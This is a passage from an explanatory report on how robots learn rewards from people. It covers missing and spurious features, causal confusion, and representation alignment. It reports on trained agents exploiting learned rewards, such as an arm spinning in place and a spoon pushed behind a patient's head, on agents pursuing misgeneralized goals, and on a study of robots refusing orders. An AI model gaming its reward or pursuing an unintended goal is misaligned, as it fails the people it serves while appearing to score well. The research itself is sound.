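The robot had no feature for the cup's distance from the participant's body. When participants kept the cup away from themselves, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19 combinations, with most of the probability on the lowest values of β. Pooling the demonstrations lowered β further. A single demonstration was enough to lower the robot's confidence, unlike in the coffee example, where "protect the laptop" fully explains route B. The difference is that the real robot compared each demonstration with 1,500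 alternatives. A path that curves around a person without saving effort, staying low, or avoiding the laptop scores poorly under every combination of the three features.

The researchers then repeated the instruction about the body from a different starting position. Some participants' paths happened to keep well away from the laptop too, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The coffee robot made the same mistake with route B. Estimating β did not reveal the mistake, because the wrong goal explained the motion. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and for one of these the robot's confidence was low. When data from all 12 participants were pooled, the robot somewhat favoured "protect the laptop", but with less confidence than when participants had actually been avoiding the laptop.

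The last case is a false alarm. Participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best possible path drops straight to the tabletop and then slides along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot interpreted as a poor attempt. It couldn't draw a clear conclusion from a single demonstration, but from all 12 together it inferred the right weights with reasonably high confidence. Alternatively, the robot's feature may have been slightly wrong. People may have understood "close to the table" differently from what the formula measured, in which case their demonstrations weren't poor.

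More demonstrations helped in the table case because they averaged out people's imprecision. They helped in the body case because the participants happened to take different kinds of path. Twelve copies of a path that avoided both the body and the laptop would have made the robot more confident in its wrong inference.

### Learning from pushes

With corrections, the robot has to react while the person is still pushing, and updating a joint belief over β and the goal is too slow. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was. The robot looks at how the push changed the features it knows about, and computes the gentlest push that would have produced the same changes. Its estimate is

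β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ reflects how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also lower it a little by accident. A much gentler push would have lowered it by that amount, so β is low.

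To check this, the researchers asked another 12 people to correct the arm once per run, changing the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its orientation. The robot didn't learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers computed what β would have been if the robot had known different subsets of the features. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and clustered near zero when it didn't. But the corrections still noticeably changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every correction would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

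The estimates of β varied widely for pushes the robot could explain, since some people correct more skilfully than others. A clumsy correction about the table can therefore look like a correction about something the robot has no feature for. So the researchers used the recorded pushes to fit the distribution of β with and without the relevant feature. The robot then estimates the probability that it can explain a new push and scales its weight update to match, so a push it almost certainly can't explain barely changes the weights.

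A user study, again with 12 participants, compared this method with ordinary learning from corrections. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, so everyone had the same goal. The researchers measured regret, the difference in feature values between the path the robot ended up taking and the intended path.

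When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced both regret (p = 0.001) and how much the robot's weights moved during learning (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, but with so few participants, this is only weak evidence that estimating β does no harm in that case. In questionnaires, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is roughly as expected, since estimating β doesn't teach the robot anything about the missing feature.

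### A missing feature or a noisy person?

A low β can mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the person is behaving erratically. The robot should ask about a missing feature, but if the person is just careless, asking about new features wastes their time and may add a useless one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a misspecified set of goals from a misspecified model of the person.

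In the coffee example, someone protecting their body would choose routes B and C, but a coin toss would also produce that pair a quarter of the time. Repeating the demonstrations would help, because coin tosses would produce B and C five times running only about once in a thousand attempts. But a robot that only estimates β can't use this evidence, because at β = 0 its model assigns the same probability to ten consistent choices as to ten erratic ones. It would need a separate check on whether the person makes the same choice in the same situation. Even that check would only rule out random noise, since someone who consistently misjudges distances would also repeat their choices.

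In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier proposed a test for missing features that checks one choice at a time. Their simulated robot can refuse orders that seem to go against the person's real preferences. A robot that lacks features refuses too often, because sensible orders look like mistakes, and it can end up serving the person worse than a robot that always obeys. In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks, for each one, whether the feature weights it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. They nearly always should, since almost any order is the best choice under some weights. If they often don't, the robot is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying.

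In the simulations, this improved the robot's performance when features were missing and didn't hurt when none were. But the test wouldn't have caught the coffee robot's problem, because each route can be explained on its own, even though the two together can't. A heavy penalty on being near the laptop explains route B, and a dislike of long routes explains route C.

A robot may also fail to explain a correction because it learned the relevant feature too narrowly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned "distance to the laptop" while the laptop stood in one place. If someone moves the laptop, the feature still measures distance to the old position. When a correction gives a low β, the robot shifts the planned and corrected paths back by the distance the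 laptop moved and recomputes β for each feature. If one feature now explains the correction, the robot updates that feature to use the laptop's new position. If none does, it concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person for data about it.

In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, the check correctly linked the laptop feature to the laptop. Without it, the robot would have learned a second laptop feature, and would presumably have needed another each time the laptop moved. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and someone has to set the threshold for a low β beforehand. Lourenço and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person.

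A missing feature is harder to detect when the robot's hypothesis space is richer. Suppose the coffee robot could learn a separate laptop penalty for each table. It could then explain route B with a heavy penalty at the first table and route C with no penalty at the second. It would be highly confident in both explanations even though it had no feature for the person's body. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem for expressive models, and say that only larger and more varied data can reduce it. Their experiments used three features and one kind of task, so they don't show how well β would warn of a missing feature when the robot's reward function is a large neural network.

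### Recent approaches

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they fit a model that may be wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of fitting the same data. The ordinary Bayesian calculation assumes that a single setting of the model's parameters produced all the data. The alternative looks for a mixture of settings whose combined predictions fit best. If the model is right, both should settle on the same answer as data accumulate. If it's wrong, the mixture typically stays spread out.

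For the coffee robot with β fixed at 1, the ordinary calculation becomes certain of "short route" as the demonstrations repeat. The mixture settles at about 66% "short route" and 34% "protect the laptop", which predicts each choice half the time. The robot could take the disagreement between the two results as a sign that its model is wrong. However, a person who chose by tossing a coin would produce the same 66% and 34%, so the robot still couldn't tell whether to look for a new feature. Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on seismic imaging, where it could reveal that the assumed sensor locations were wrong. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a robot learning from a handful of demonstrations.

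In several recent methods, the robot asks the person questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, and the follow-up *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) look for features that the demonstrations neglected, but both start from a given list of candidate features. If nearness to the person's body isn't on the list, the robot won't ask about it. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals and has the robot ask a clarifying question when the expected information is worth the interruption. In the earlier *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when β is below a threshold.

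People can also say what is wrong. "Keep that away from me" identifies the missing feature far more directly than repeated detours do. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model checks whether the robot's current list of features covers a correction like this. If not, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. In a simulated navigation task where the robot's only problem was a missing feature, the robot then learned the best possible behaviour, scoring 1.00 on a scale from worst to best. The score was 0.64 when the same language model rewrote the whole list at once.

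This way, the robot doesn't have to interpret a low β to work out from the motion alone whether something is missing, but the person has to notice the problem and put it into words. The language model also relies on common sense about what people usually want, which the researchers say breaks down for unusual personal preferences. Common sense is enough to handle hot coffee near someone's body, but if the person had taken route B for a reason few others share, the robot would need a fuller explanation.

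## What happens when the representation includes things the person does not care about?

Designers can try to avoid leaving out a feature the robot needs by giving it every feature they can think of, or the whole camera image. This input probably includes the right feature, along with many that are irrelevant to what the person wants. Some of the irrelevant features will happen to correlate with good behaviour in the training data. A robot that relies on these spurious correlations can fit its training data very well and still fail when they no longer hold.

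### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by behavioural cloning. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It accurately predicts the driver's actions in the recordings, but it drives badly because the light only comes on after someone has braked. An identical network with the dashboard masked out has to rely on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives well. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of on what causes them.

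Beyond the brake light illustration, de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action, which often predicts the next one, to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's actions in new demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

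They also cite an experiment by other researchers in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that saw the car's recent positions predicted new demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

New demonstrations don't reveal the problem because an expert produced them too, so the light still comes on when it should. Once the network is driving, its own actions determine whether the light is on. The network thus causes a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

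To find out which features matter, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of its features, then tried different subsets. Using scores of how well each subset performed, they recovered most of the lost performance on the control tasks within tens of attempts, and all of it on two of the three Atari games. But a robot learning from a person usually has no such scores. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations avoids the need for them, and it helped on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

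Others have since developed remedies for particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat their own previous action. Its method needs only recordings because the misleading feature is known in advance. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting situation to work out which features the policy can safely ignore. Their method needs no further help from the expert, and they tested it on two simple control systems.

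*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a persistent risk, including for large pretrained robot models. Apart from the labor-intensive option of repeatedly asking the expert, each variety of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about the source of the problem, with some blaming the feedback from a policy's actions to its later inputs rather than a mistake about causes.

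### Rewards that pass their tests

The problem remains when the robot infers a reward. Suppose a lamp always stands next to the laptop in the coffee example, so lamp nearness equals laptop nearness on every route. If the person takes the detour in three out of four demonstrations, a robot with both features splits the penalty of 1.05 evenly between them, as it would have with laptop and body nearness.

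If someone then takes the lamp away, the robot predicts that the person will detour around the laptop only 51% of the time, although the person would still do so 75% of the time. If the lamp is by the short route and the laptop is not, the robot again predicts a detour 51% of the time, while someone who doesn't care about lamps would detour 27% of the time.

In 2022, Tien and colleagues were the first to systematically study this failure in rewards learned from comparisons. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

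Each task came with a true reward function, which the researchers used to decide which of two trajectories was better. They got trajectories of varying quality by having a trained policy act at random anywhere from none to all of the time. A neural network then learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, and a robot practised for a million steps to maximise it. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

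| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the robots' behaviour scored higher on the learned reward than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the scores were 277 and 124. The robots therefore hadn't simply failed to find good behaviour.

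The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of 324 trajectories, so the network was trained on only 324 different motions. A formula supplied the answer to every comparison, and no people took part.

### Behind the patient's head

The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and past it, sometimes behind the head. Let d be how far the spoon is behind the mouth, in centimetres, so that d is negative in front of the face. A reward for being close to the mouth should be −|d|, which is highest at d = 0. In almost all the training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front. When d is negative, −|d| and d are equal, so a network that rewards d itself ranks those trajectories correctly. The two rewards differ only behind the mouth, where at 20 cm the correct reward is −20 but the network's is +20.

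The spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter, so it wasn't a surplus feature. The network learned the wrong function of it because the data couldn't distinguish that function from the correct one.

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward doesn't depend on joint speed, but higher speed was slightly correlated with higher reward in the training data, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight hardly affected any comparison at the speeds in the training data. But the robot could spin much faster, and the small weight multiplied by a very large speed was enough to outweigh missing the target.

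A test set drawn from the same source as the training data measures how well the learned reward ranks ordinary trajectories. But a robot maximising that reward searches for the highest-scoring trajectory, which may be an unusual one that scores highest only because its reward is overestimated. The more thoroughly the robot searches, the more likely it is to find such a trajectory.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees that a policy optimised for the learned reward will be close to the best possible. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which the policy can still be very bad. So we can conclude little from an accuracy of 97% unless we know which trajectories the test covered.

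### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made the failure worse. In Reacher, they removed features that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds. The robot did better as they removed more of these distractors, and far better once none were left. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a feature that mattered.

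They also made the simulated person less reliable. When answers followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, fewer than 3% were wrong. The robot still performed much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. More comparisons didn't average out the errors, and with noisy answers the larger dataset appeared to make performance worse. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy answers was slightly closer to the true reward on the training trajectories than the one learned from clean answers, but slightly further from it in the situations the robot reached when it optimised the learned reward.

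Hiding relevant features also greatly reduced success. In another Feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with a learned reward, but only 4% of the time when the reward network's input left out what happened to the food. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden from its policy, so a policy can succeed without that information if the reward is accurate.

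In Itch Scratching, the network had all the measurements it needed but still didn't learn what counts as a scratch. A scratch requires touching the right spot, moving a minimum distance from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. More data, a larger network and fewer distractors didn't solve this, but adding a single feature that indicated whether the robot had just scratched improved performance dramatically. So the advice to remove features has limits. Irrelevant low-level features can mislead the network, but a well-chosen high-level feature can mean it doesn't have to learn a complicated rule.

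Another task, Half Cheetah, suggests that the failure is less likely when the reward depends almost entirely on one of the network's inputs. Here, that input was the forward speed of a simulated running robot. With enough comparisons, the learned reward ranked good policies roughly correctly.

### Remedies

Tien and colleagues tried two ways to stop the robot exploiting the learned reward. They first penalised it for visiting situations unlike those in the training data, using a second network to recognise them. The robot exploited the second network as well, and did even worse. They then spent 50 rounds collecting new trajectories from the robot's current policy, comparing them and updating the reward. This should in principle expose the mistakes the robot is exploiting, but performance stayed poor. They describe this test as preliminary.

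Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, focused on choosing better comparisons from a fixed set of trajectories. They built six small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the agent in the training data goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

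Their method picks the trajectory whose ranking would be most informative for the reward network, then uses the person's answers to insert it into a single ordered list, which yields a comparison with every trajectory already there. In a world with lava to avoid, the average score rose from 8.7 with standard preference learning to 17.7. The gain was small in a task about fetching keys, and every method did badly in a task about going to a particular door. With five runs per task, the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". They also kept noise in the answers low, and errors could harm a method that derives many comparisons from each answer.

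Better selection can't help if two features always occur together in the data, like the lamp and the laptop. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), who study rewards for language models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add that separating the effects of two factors takes a lot of data if they nearly always occur together. Someone has to supply cases where one appears without the other, or another kind of information.

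The person's reason is one such kind of information. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward networks on simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. When the researchers swapped the colours, a standard network's accuracy fell from 98% to 54% on a task about picking up the cube. The accuracy of a network that worked from images fell from 100% to 5% on a task about pulling the cube, so it was choosing almost entirely by colour. These results confirm the earlier finding and show that testing on data where the suspected correlation is reversed can reveal the failure.

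In Hwang and colleagues' method, each comparison comes with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in the network's representation of trajectories. The network is trained to predict the preference using only the part of the representation that lies along that direction. One version also pushes the two trajectories' scores on everything else to be equal. In the image-based tests with four tasks, this version reached at least 96% accuracy after the colour swap, while the accuracy of a network trained on the same four tasks without reasons ranged from 53% to 87%. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the networks trained without reasons, but did help the new method.

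A network can't learn from the word "larger" alone which part of an image shows size. The reason was the same in all four tasks, but the larger cube was red in two and blue in the other two, so only size matched the reason every time. The experiments therefore don't show that a reason would help if the larger cube were red in every task. All the tests were in simulation, and a program wrote the reasons, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

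The person could also change the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a laptop next to a cup, where the person cares only about the laptop. Pulling the robot's arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, and none of their models could identify from such movements which object to avoid. They propose that the person move the laptop instead, while the robot's motion stays fixed. Nothing else in the scene changes, so only the laptop can explain the edit.

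With this input, a network that received hand-built descriptions of the gripper's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature. Two networks that had to infer these relations learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers generated all the edits themselves and haven't yet tested whether people would choose to give such feedback. For the coffee robot, though, moving the lamp once would be more useful than a thousand demonstrations with the lamp in place. The comparison questions in *Asking Smarter Questions* serve the same purpose.

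### When the reward is right but the policy isn't

A robot can also pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different goal.

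*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that could see the correct reward throughout. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always went in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly.

The CoinRun agent's mistake is in its policy, while the mistake in Tien and colleagues' robots is in the learned reward. The CoinRun agent scores badly on its reward when the coin moves, so practice with the coin in other places corrects the mistake. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The spinning arm already scores very well on its learned reward, so further practice only makes it better at the wrong thing.

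A robot that learns its reward from a person can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out for AI systems in general. *GIFT* (2026), which is about robots, uses "misgeneralization" differently, to mean that a learned reward gives unreliable scores on unfamiliar inputs. This report would count that as a mistake in the reward.

The amount of variety needed depends on the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) argues that a little may not be enough. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only 1% of training levels, pursuing it lowers the average score by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may therefore never correct it. In two of the paper's simulated maze tasks, ordinary training needed the right and wrong goals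 to conflict in about 10% of levels to avoid the wrong goal. In a third, about 1% was enough.

One approach is to train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, since an agent with the wrong goal will do worst where that goal conflicts with the intended one. A policy that comes close to minimising its worst shortfall provably can't do much worse than the best policy on any mix of levels. In practice, such methods usually still worked when conflicts were too rare for ordinary training to cope. In one task, however, a version that estimated the best possible score poorly did worse than ordinary training. The approach also relies on a correct reward in the rare levels where the goals conflict. A robot that has learned its reward from a person may have the wrong reward in those situations, and more practice there would reinforce the mistake.

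## What does it mean for a robot's representation to match a person's?

The coffee robot misread its demonstrations when it had no feature for the person's body, and a lamp misled it when it had a feature the person didn't care about. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues treat both as failures of representation alignment, meaning that the robot doesn't interpret its observations the way the person does. They propose a formula for measuring how well two representations match.

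### Recovering the person's representation

A person and a robot at the same table go through the same sequence of states, s, but they sense it differently. The person's eyes and ears give them observations o_H, while the robot's cameras and joint sensors give it observations o_R. The person attends to a few things that matter for the task, forming a representation that Bobu and colleagues write as φ_H(o_H). The robot computes its own representation, φ_R(o_R). The person acts and judges based on φ_H, but the robot interprets those actions and judgements as if they were based on φ_R.

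The formula for alignment is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × dim(φ_R)

F is a matrix that turns the robot's features into weighted sums, one for each of the person's features. The formula adds up the squared differences between these sums and the person's actual features over all state sequences, using the F that makes the total smallest. The last term is a penalty equal to λ, which the designer chooses, times dim(φ_R), the number of quantities in the robot's representation. The score is never above zero, and higher is better.

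Bobu and colleagues derive this from four requirements. The representation should capture everything relevant to the task, because otherwise no choice of F can bring the error to zero. It should also leave out what is irrelevant, which is the purpose of the penalty.

Getting from the robot's representation to the person's should also take little human effort, which is why F has to be linear. If any function were allowed, raw camera images would count as a near-perfect match, because some function of the pixels gives the cup's distance from the laptop. But learning that function could take an enormous number of labelled examples. A weighted sum is far easier to learn, though it can represent far fewer relationships. For instance, no weighted sum of the cup's and laptop's coordinates gives the distance between them.

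The last requirement is that people can understand the representation. The formula has no separate term for this because Bobu and colleagues think it takes little extra work. Once the robot has an estimate of F, it can show the person a scene together with its guess at the person's features. The person would still need those guesses in a form they can understand, such as words or pictures.

### What a good match guarantees

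Suppose recovery is exact, so that φ_H = Fᵀφ_R in every state, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of their own features, θᵀφ_H. Then

θᵀφ_H = θᵀFᵀφ_R = (Fθ)ᵀφ_R

The robot can therefore express the person's reward as a weighted sum of its own features, with weights Fθ. This holds for every θ, so the same representation still works if the person's priorities change, or for someone else who weighs the same features differently.

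When Fᵀφ_R recovers φ_H exactly, the robot can compute anything the person computes from φ_H, including weighted sums, more complicated rewards, and choices of action. A robot that copies actions therefore doesn't have to average over situations that the person tells apart.

If recovery is only approximate, let ε be the largest error, measured as the length of the vector Fᵀφ_R − φ_H, on any trajectory. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

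|θᵀFᵀφ_R − θᵀφ_H| ≤ ‖θ‖ε

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. A robot that picks the best trajectory under the approximate reward loses at most 2‖θ‖ε compared with the truly best one, because it can overrate its own choice by ‖θ‖ε and underrate the best by the same amount.

This guarantee holds only if ε bounds the error on every trajectory the robot might choose. A small average error isn't enough, as the spinning arm example showed. The guarantee also covers only the existence of suitable weights, so the robot still has to find them from what the person does.

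### Scoring the coffee robot

Take the four routes from the earlier examples and suppose that the person's representation consists of laptop nearness and body nearness. (The robot already has path length, so it can be left out.)

| | Laptop nearness | Body nearness | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Route B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Route D | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

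A robot whose only features are the sum and the difference of laptop nearness and body nearness recovers the person's representation exactly. Half the sum plus half the difference is laptop nearness, and half the sum minus half the difference is body nearness. The robot's score is −2λ. If the person puts a weight of −2 on laptop nearness and ignores their body, the robot needs a weight of −1 on both the sum and the difference to produce identical rewards, even though people wouldn't normally describe their wishes that way.

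Suppose instead that the robot has only laptop nearness. It recovers the laptop column perfectly. Its best linear guess at body nearness is half the laptop nearness, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the four routes. The true values are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 4, which total 6. The score is therefore −6 − λ, which is higher than −2λ whenever λ is above 6. So when the penalty is large enough, the robot scores higher by leaving out something the person cares about.

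By this measure, the sum is a better single feature than laptop nearness. The sum alone leaves a squared error of 4, so it scores better than the complete pair once λ exceeds 4. But the sum is the same for routes C and D, so a robot with only that feature could never tell someone guarding a laptop from someone guarding their body.

The same recovery error can be harmless or serious depending on the goal. When the robot represents only laptop nearness, its largest error is on route D, where its estimate of body nearness is too low by 2. For someone with a weight of −2 on body nearness, that feature contributes −4 to route D's reward, but the robot's version contributes 0. The difference of 4 equals ‖θ‖ε, the maximum the bound allows. For someone with a weight of −2 on laptop nearness and none on body nearness, the robot's reward is correct on every route.

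### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and sorted the representations into four kinds.

The simplest representation is the raw observations, which end-to-end methods use unchanged. A feature set is a list of quantities, each with its own meaning, like the nearness features above. An embedding is also a short list of numbers, but a neural network learns them all together and nobody assigns them meanings in advance.

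A graph consists of items and the links between them. In a knowledge graph, "mug" and "table" might be items linked by "on top of". Other graphs break a task into subtasks, or record which variables depend on which. Graphs help when a robot needs background knowledge, for example to interpret a vague command. But if a step in the plan fails and the graph contains no alternative, the robot may have no way to recover.

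| Representation | Contains what the person uses? | Size | Linear recovery | Readable by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | Very large | Difficult | No |
| Feature set | Only if someone supplied it | Grows with each feature | Easy if complete, harder with many extra features | Yes |
| Embedding | Depends on the training | Small, fixed by the designer | Easy if training separated the right things | Sometimes, by its designer |
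| Graph | Only if the builder included it | Links can grow with the square of the items | Easy if complete, harder if large | Yes |

The row for graphs is the most speculative, because a graph must be turned into a list of numbers before a matrix can multiply it, and none of the measured comparisons in the review include a graph.

The training method strongly affects what an embedding captures. In unsupervised training, a designer gives the network a substitute task, such as reconstructing an image or predicting the next one, hoping that it will learn a useful embedding. That embedding may have little to do with what a person cares about. Supervised training uses human input, which makes the embedding more likely to contain the relevant information.

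Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure improves alignment but always requires human effort. People have to provide a lot of varied task data for raw observations, build and extend the structure for feature sets and graphs, and devise good substitute tasks for embeddings.

### The few measurements

Few researchers have measured alignment in robots, and the review found only three comparisons close to its formula. In one, Tucker, Zhou and Shah found that embeddings trained partly on human task data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.

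In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, people taught a robot one feature at a time. With good features, the error was about a third of what it was with raw observations, but this advantage largely disappeared when the features were noisy. The error was the distance between rewards rather than between features, so the comparison tested what the robot could do with the representation for particular goals.

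The closest match to the formula's recovery term is in *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained embeddings by asking which two of three trajectories are most alike, and tested them in a small grid world and on a simulated arm. Each arm trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. The simulated person cared about four features, including the cup's distance from a laptop and from a person. To measure recovery, the researchers froze each embedding, fitted a linear regression from it to the four features on 80% of the trajectories, and computed the error on the other 20%.

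With enough answers, the similarity-based embeddings recovered the features better than embeddings trained to reconstruct trajectories or predict preferences. Training on preferences often produced a worse starting point for learning new rewards than a network with random weights, which contains no misleading correlations. With only 100 answers on the robot arm, the similarity-based embedding was no better than a random network for learning rewards.

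The researchers then collected 100 answers from each of ten people. The resulting embedding predicted the true features about twice as well as a random one, a smaller gain than in simulation. There were only two features this time, and the researchers had described both to the participants beforehand.

### Problems with the definition

Nobody can observe φ_H, and describing the features to participants was a way around this. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, state that the form of a person's representation is unavailable, and they approximate it using answers about a limited set of videos. In simulations, researchers choose φ_H themselves. All of these experiments therefore measure how well a robot's representation matches a researcher's list of features, which may differ from what people would use on their own.

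Watching what people do can't fully determine φ_H either. Someone who weighs laptop nearness and body nearness can give every route the same reward as someone who weighs their sum and difference. But the robot's score depends on which pair the researcher uses as φ_H. If it is the sum and difference, a robot with laptop nearness alone has a squared error of 12 instead of 6.

The penalty has a similar problem with units. Measuring nearness in units half as large doubles every value and raises the error from 6 to 24, so λ would have to be four times as large to have the same effect. Counting more routes also raises the total error but not the penalty. Bobu and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 when they rescored earlier results with their formula. At that value, the penalty would be about 0.2 for the 2,037 numbers describing the arm's trajectory and 0.0006 for a six-number embedding. Whether 0.2 is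 a large penalty depends on how the researchers scale the features.

A more serious weakness is that the number of features is a poor measure of their relevance. Suppose one of the robot's two features is body nearness and the other is the sum of laptop nearness and lamp nearness. The penalty is the same as for the correct pair. If the lamp stands beside the laptop on every route that counts towards the score, the recovery error is also zero, although the robot will make mistakes as soon as someone moves the lamp. The penalty also rises by a full λ for a feature that never changes, even though such a feature can't mislead the robot.

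A feature can also be relevant but too narrow, which *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* treats as a separate error from missing and irrelevant features. Its example is a robot that avoids the laptop when the person wants it to avoid all electronics. In a simulated test where the only problem was a too-narrow feature, a method that could only add features scored 0.59 on a scale from worst to best behaviour. Starting from an exhaustive list and removing features scored 0.70, and a method that could also widen existing features scored 0.91. Bobu and colleagues' formula has no term for features that are too narrow. It would lower the laptop feature's score only if the states it adds up include some with a phone or another device on the table.

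Full recovery is also more than a single task requires, as in the example of the person guarding only the laptop. It makes most sense for a robot that will do many tasks for someone, and Bobu and colleagues extend φ_H to cover everything that matters across those tasks. Some features will then be irrelevant to the robot's current task. Because these can correlate with the relevant ones, Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, suggest that the robot select a subset of features for each task.

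With several people, the robot could combine everyone's features, align with each person separately, or start from a shared representation and adapt it to each person. Combining everyone's features makes the list longer and so increases the penalty, even if no one person uses most of the list.

Bobu and colleagues present the formula as a standard for comparing methods. They call finding the best φ_R intractable and don't offer a way to do it. Using the formula for comparison seems reasonable, as long as researchers report its two terms separately so that readers can see when a small representation is missing a feature.

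### Comparing patterns of similarity

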